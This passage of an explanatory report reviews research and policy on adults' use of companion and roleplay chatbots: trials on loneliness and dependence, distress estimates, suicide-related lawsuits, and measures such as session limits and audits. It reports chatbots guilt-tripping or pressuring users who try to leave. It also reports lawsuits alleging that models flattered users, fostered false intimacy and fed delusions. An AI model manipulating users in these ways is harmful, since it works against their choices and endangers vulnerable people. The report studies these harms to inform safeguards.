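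The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. After adjustment for time spent, both voice groups ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, although these advantages shrank or vanished with longer daily use. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. Adjusting for time makes these comparisons a little less reliable, because the conditions affected how long people talked.

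The most quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and had less human contact. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign anyone to a longer or shorter time. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the two questions the team registered in advance, which were about voice and topic, not heavy use.

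On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

Participants in the trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, while Character.AI's customers typically spend two hours. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the heavy use that causes most concern.

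### Chatbots that behave like friends

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects its users. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers, from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, found a pattern in these numbers that made a model joke, express feelings and show interest in the user's life. They added or subtracted this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the model, from cold to very warm. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

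In the first session, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only four points. Yet users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, so a rule against only extreme displays of affection would not cover that version.

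The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being. People who discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the separate group, so that comparison is less certain. They suggest that the emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful without doing direct damage.

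The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. They found it in 23% of participants and estimated one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rose to one additional case for every 11 people when they compared warm, emotional conversations with cold, political ones.

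The researchers measured wanting by asking participants once a week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot and some sadness would be normal. So these figures don't mean that 23% of users became addicted, but they are a plausible early warning, particularly for products whose whole appeal is a warm character.

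*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence that companions are not addictive for everyone. However, if one user in 100 became seriously dependent, the companion group of about 90 people would be expected to include only one.

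None of these trials assigned adults to romantic or sexual roleplay.

### A year with Character.AI

The best long-term evidence about a roleplay service comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to use them more for companionship later and to share more about themselves. This was true even of some who hadn't started out looking for company.

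Those who kept up heavier use had lower well-being at the end, after adjustment for their well-being at the start. They also spent less time with others in person, which statistically explained much of the association. This effect was small. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact (0.17 × 0.14).

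The survey can't establish whether chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends kept using chatbots, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second round. It also lost about 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the survey website, and the most intensive Character.AI users were less likely to return. Romantic or intimate partners made up less than 4% of the relationships that continuing users described, so the survey can't show much about romance.

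### Signs of distress, and lawsuits by adults

A harm too rare to appear in a trial can still affect many people on a large service. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the company's own estimates of the percentage of users who showed signs of distress in a given week. The last column applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users reported in *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*.

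| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

One person can appear in more than one row, and the figures include minors. OpenAI warns that finding enough of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots* notes that 5.3% of Americans had suicidal thoughts in 2024. This doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy, because the 5.3% covers a whole year and includes thoughts that people might never mention to a chatbot.

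In November 2025, lawyers sued OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They alleged that the company released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that the model was manipulative and excessively agreeable (Fortune, 2025). A court later combined 12 ChatGPT cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists the ages of the five people whose deaths were at issue in the first eight cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. By July 2026 there were about two dozen lawsuits, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

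One case concerns Austin Gordon, who died by suicide at 40. In *Tell Everyone*, Cole (2026) reports that Gordon began using ChatGPT in 2023, mainly for silly stories and jokes. In early 2024 he told it he loved it, to see what would happen, and it replied that it appreciated him. By 2025 it answered, "I love you too." His mother's lawsuit alleges that features such as memory and excessive flattery drew him into a false intimacy.

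Another lawsuit alleges that before Jonathan Gavalas, 36, killed himself, Google's Gemini drew him into delusions that it was his wife. Google said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). A third lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT worsened the paranoia of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother.

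These are allegations, and lawsuits can't show how often such harm occurs, because adults who use chatbots without trouble don't sue. The cases also concern general assistants, not roleplay apps. But they involve adults, whom even a perfect age check would have admitted.

### What adults gain

Relief from loneliness is the best-studied benefit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which talking to an AI companion made people less lonely, largely because they felt heard. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that among 291 older adults living alone, frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. But *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three small randomized trials, with 190 participants,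 and found no significant reduction in loneliness, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reviews stronger evidence for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for open-ended companions. A good result from an app that teaches exercises for depression therefore doesn't give us reason to expect the same from a chatbot that roleplays a jealous character.

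Sexual roleplay lets adults explore fantasies in private, without having to persuade or embarrass a partner. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), some users valued exploring desires they feared others would find unacceptable. The same study describes how easy access and being able to customize every detail can encourage compulsive use. It deals with people who described themselves as hooked, so it can't show how many others enjoy sexual roleplay without difficulty.

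For many users, the appeal is writing a story. Kieserman and colleagues point out that people were writing roleplay and fan fiction together on sites such as LiveJournal long before language models. A chatbot is available at midnight and will continue a plot that a human partner might tire of. Kieserman and colleagues also cite research suggesting that chatbots can help people build social skills. For example, an adult could practice refusing an unreasonable request or telling a parent they are gay. To show that this works, researchers would have to observe whether the real conversation later goes better, because practicing with a character that always gives in might lead the user to expect the same from people.

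### How far does the autonomy argument go?

The Decoder reported that Sam Altman defended his promise to treat adults like adults by writing that "we are not the elected moral police of the world." Adults are free to read violent novels and have unwise love affairs. A company that forbids a lawful story because a few readers might react badly restricts everyone else.

Critics reply that a user's age doesn't show how vulnerable they are. Gordon was 40, and Gavalas was going through a divorce when he turned to Gemini, according to his family's lawyer. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system can intensify the emotions people already have, with good results for some and bad for others. An age check can't tell these people apart, and someone who was well when they passed it may not be well a year later.

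Defenders of adult access can answer that this is equally true of alcohol, gambling and many other lawful products. That is a good argument against banning roleplay for all adults. Requiring adults to prove they are mentally well would also be wrong, because it would demand very private information and exclude many people who would come to no harm.

But lawful products often have safety rules, as Britain's limits on online slots show. The autonomy argument is also much stronger for what a story contains than for how the app treats its user. Even if an adult has asked for a possessive character, an app that pressures them to stay after they say goodnight is working against their choice to leave. One adult's consent also doesn't cover harm to someone else, such as Soelberg's mother.

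Adults also need to know what they are choosing. Kirk and colleagues found that people's first impressions of a warm chatbot overstate how much they will like it after a month. A company that describes only the immediate pleasure fails to tell new users that they may like the chatbot less over time, which they would want to know.

### A ban on pleas to stay

This measure has the best direct evidence. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps, each after a short conversation written by another AI model. Five of the apps responded with manipulation, such as guilt-tripping or pressuring the user, 37% of the time on average, from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Character.AI did so 26.5% of the time. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, never did, so a friendly chatbot can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

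The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They randomly assigned the chatbot's reply and measured how long people stayed.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A promise of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| The character grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
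| A complaint about getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A protest that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

A minute's delay is trivial on its own. To show that a ban reduces dependence, a trial would need to compare the same app with and without these replies for months, measuring total use, sleep and whether people who want to cut down succeed.

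A ban would also have to allow for fiction, since a kidnapper in a thriller might say that nobody is leaving. When a user says they are logging off, the app could drop the roleplay and say a plain goodbye. This would have almost no effect on privacy, because software can recognize a goodbye without storing it. But many users close the app without saying goodbye, and a character can pressure them before they try to leave. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that her companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. A useful rule would cover that kind of pressure too, unless the user had asked for it as part of the story.

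### Session limits and breaks

Heavy use is linked to loneliness, but that doesn't show that a daily limit would make anyone less lonely. Testing this would require a trial that assigns some heavy users to a limit and others to none, tracks their use of other chatbots, and measures their loneliness and time with other people. Character.AI's two-hour limit for minors was a step toward removing them, not a test of whether limits help.

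Length may also be the wrong thing to limit. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) suggests that how often young adults turn to chatbots, and how this changes over time, indicates dependence better than session length does. Someone who checks a companion 40 times a day for two minutes each time would stay within a two-hour limit. Limits that users choose themselves may do little, since customers in the Finnish gambling trial set limits but didn't lose less money.

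Breaks are a milder measure. OpenAI has added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, but the results it published with them cover the quality of the model's replies, not whether users stopped or felt better afterward. A trial could compare a reminder that users can dismiss with a pause they can't skip, and record whether users go to sleep or go straight back to chatting.

Both measures intrude little on privacy if the app records only times. To enforce one limit across several services, an operator would need to recognize the same person on all of them, which would intrude much more.

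### Self-exclusion

The case for self-exclusion rests on an analogy with gambling registers such as GAMSTOP. A roleplay app could let users lock their accounts for six months and prevent them from undoing the decision that night. The lock should appeal to some users who describe themselves as addicted, but they could still open a new account with another email address.

A register shared by many companies would be harder to evade than a lock on each service. But it would list people who feel unable to control their use of intimate chatbots, and a leak could humiliate them. For now, a lock on each service is the better choice because it needs no information the company doesn't already have.

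Researchers could offer the lock to a random half of the users who say they want to quit, then measure their total chatbot use and mood. They should watch for distress in the first weeks. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users reacted as if they were grieving, according to De Freitas and colleagues. People who choose to quit may cope better, but an app should still let them save their stories and reduce their use gradually.

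### Crisis detection

OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged 91% of the replies from its October 2025 model acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also began using a slower reasoning model for some conversations that showed acute distress, and planned to let users name a trusted contact, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

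Better replies are worth having, but they may not prevent deaths. The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If Google's account is correct, Gavalas received repeated referrals to a hotline. Researchers would need to find out whether people who receive a particular response then contact a friend or a doctor, and whether they later harm themselves. Because suicide is rare, such a study would have to be very large.

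False alarms limit what an operator can do. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, write about suicidal plans in a given week. If software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. Roleplay would probably cause more false alarms, since characters often talk about dying.

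The app's response should therefore do little harm if the alarm is false. The app can pause the story, drop the character's voice and ask whether the user is safe. Software has to read every conversation for this to work, but no person has to read them. Alerting a relative or an employee intrudes far more on the user's privacy and could discourage people from mentioning suicidal thoughts at all. An operator should alert anyone only if the user has agreed in advance or the danger appears immediate.

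### Slower access for new users

A service could limit adults to shorter sessions for their first few weeks, or delay features such as romantic characters and unprompted messages from the app. No study has tested this directly on chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that intensive early use predicts heavier use later, which gives the idea some support, but the people who start intensively may be those who most want a companion.

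In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was still growing in the fourth week, after much of the novelty had worn off, which suggests that a short delay might not be enough. A test of slower access would have to follow people well beyond the waiting period to see whether the delay prevented dependence or just postponed it.

The delay would also give software more time to detect a minor who had passed the age check. But the service would have to keep a lasting record of each account, and adults who wanted anonymity could no longer use a new account for every story. Many would find the wait patronizing, and some would move to a service without one.

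### Independent audits

De Freitas and colleagues showed that outsiders can audit part of an app without seeing any customer's chats. Two of the researchers independently judged each reply and agreed almost every time. Regulators could run the same test after every major update and publish the results for each app. Longer simulated conversations could show whether a character demands reassurance, or whether it stays in role when the user describes a real crisis.

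However, simulated users can't become lonely, so to measure harm to actual adults, auditors would need figures on hours of use and crisis alerts, and well-being surveys from users who agree to take part. The company could supply the usage figures as totals, and researchers could ask volunteers to donate particular conversations. This would expose much less private information than giving auditors every chat, although volunteers may differ from other users.

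Auditing protects users only if companies fix what auditors find, and no trial has shown that audited chatbots harm fewer adults. But a company that profits from long conversations shouldn't be the only judge of whether they are good for its customers. Outside audits would also help show which of the other measures work.
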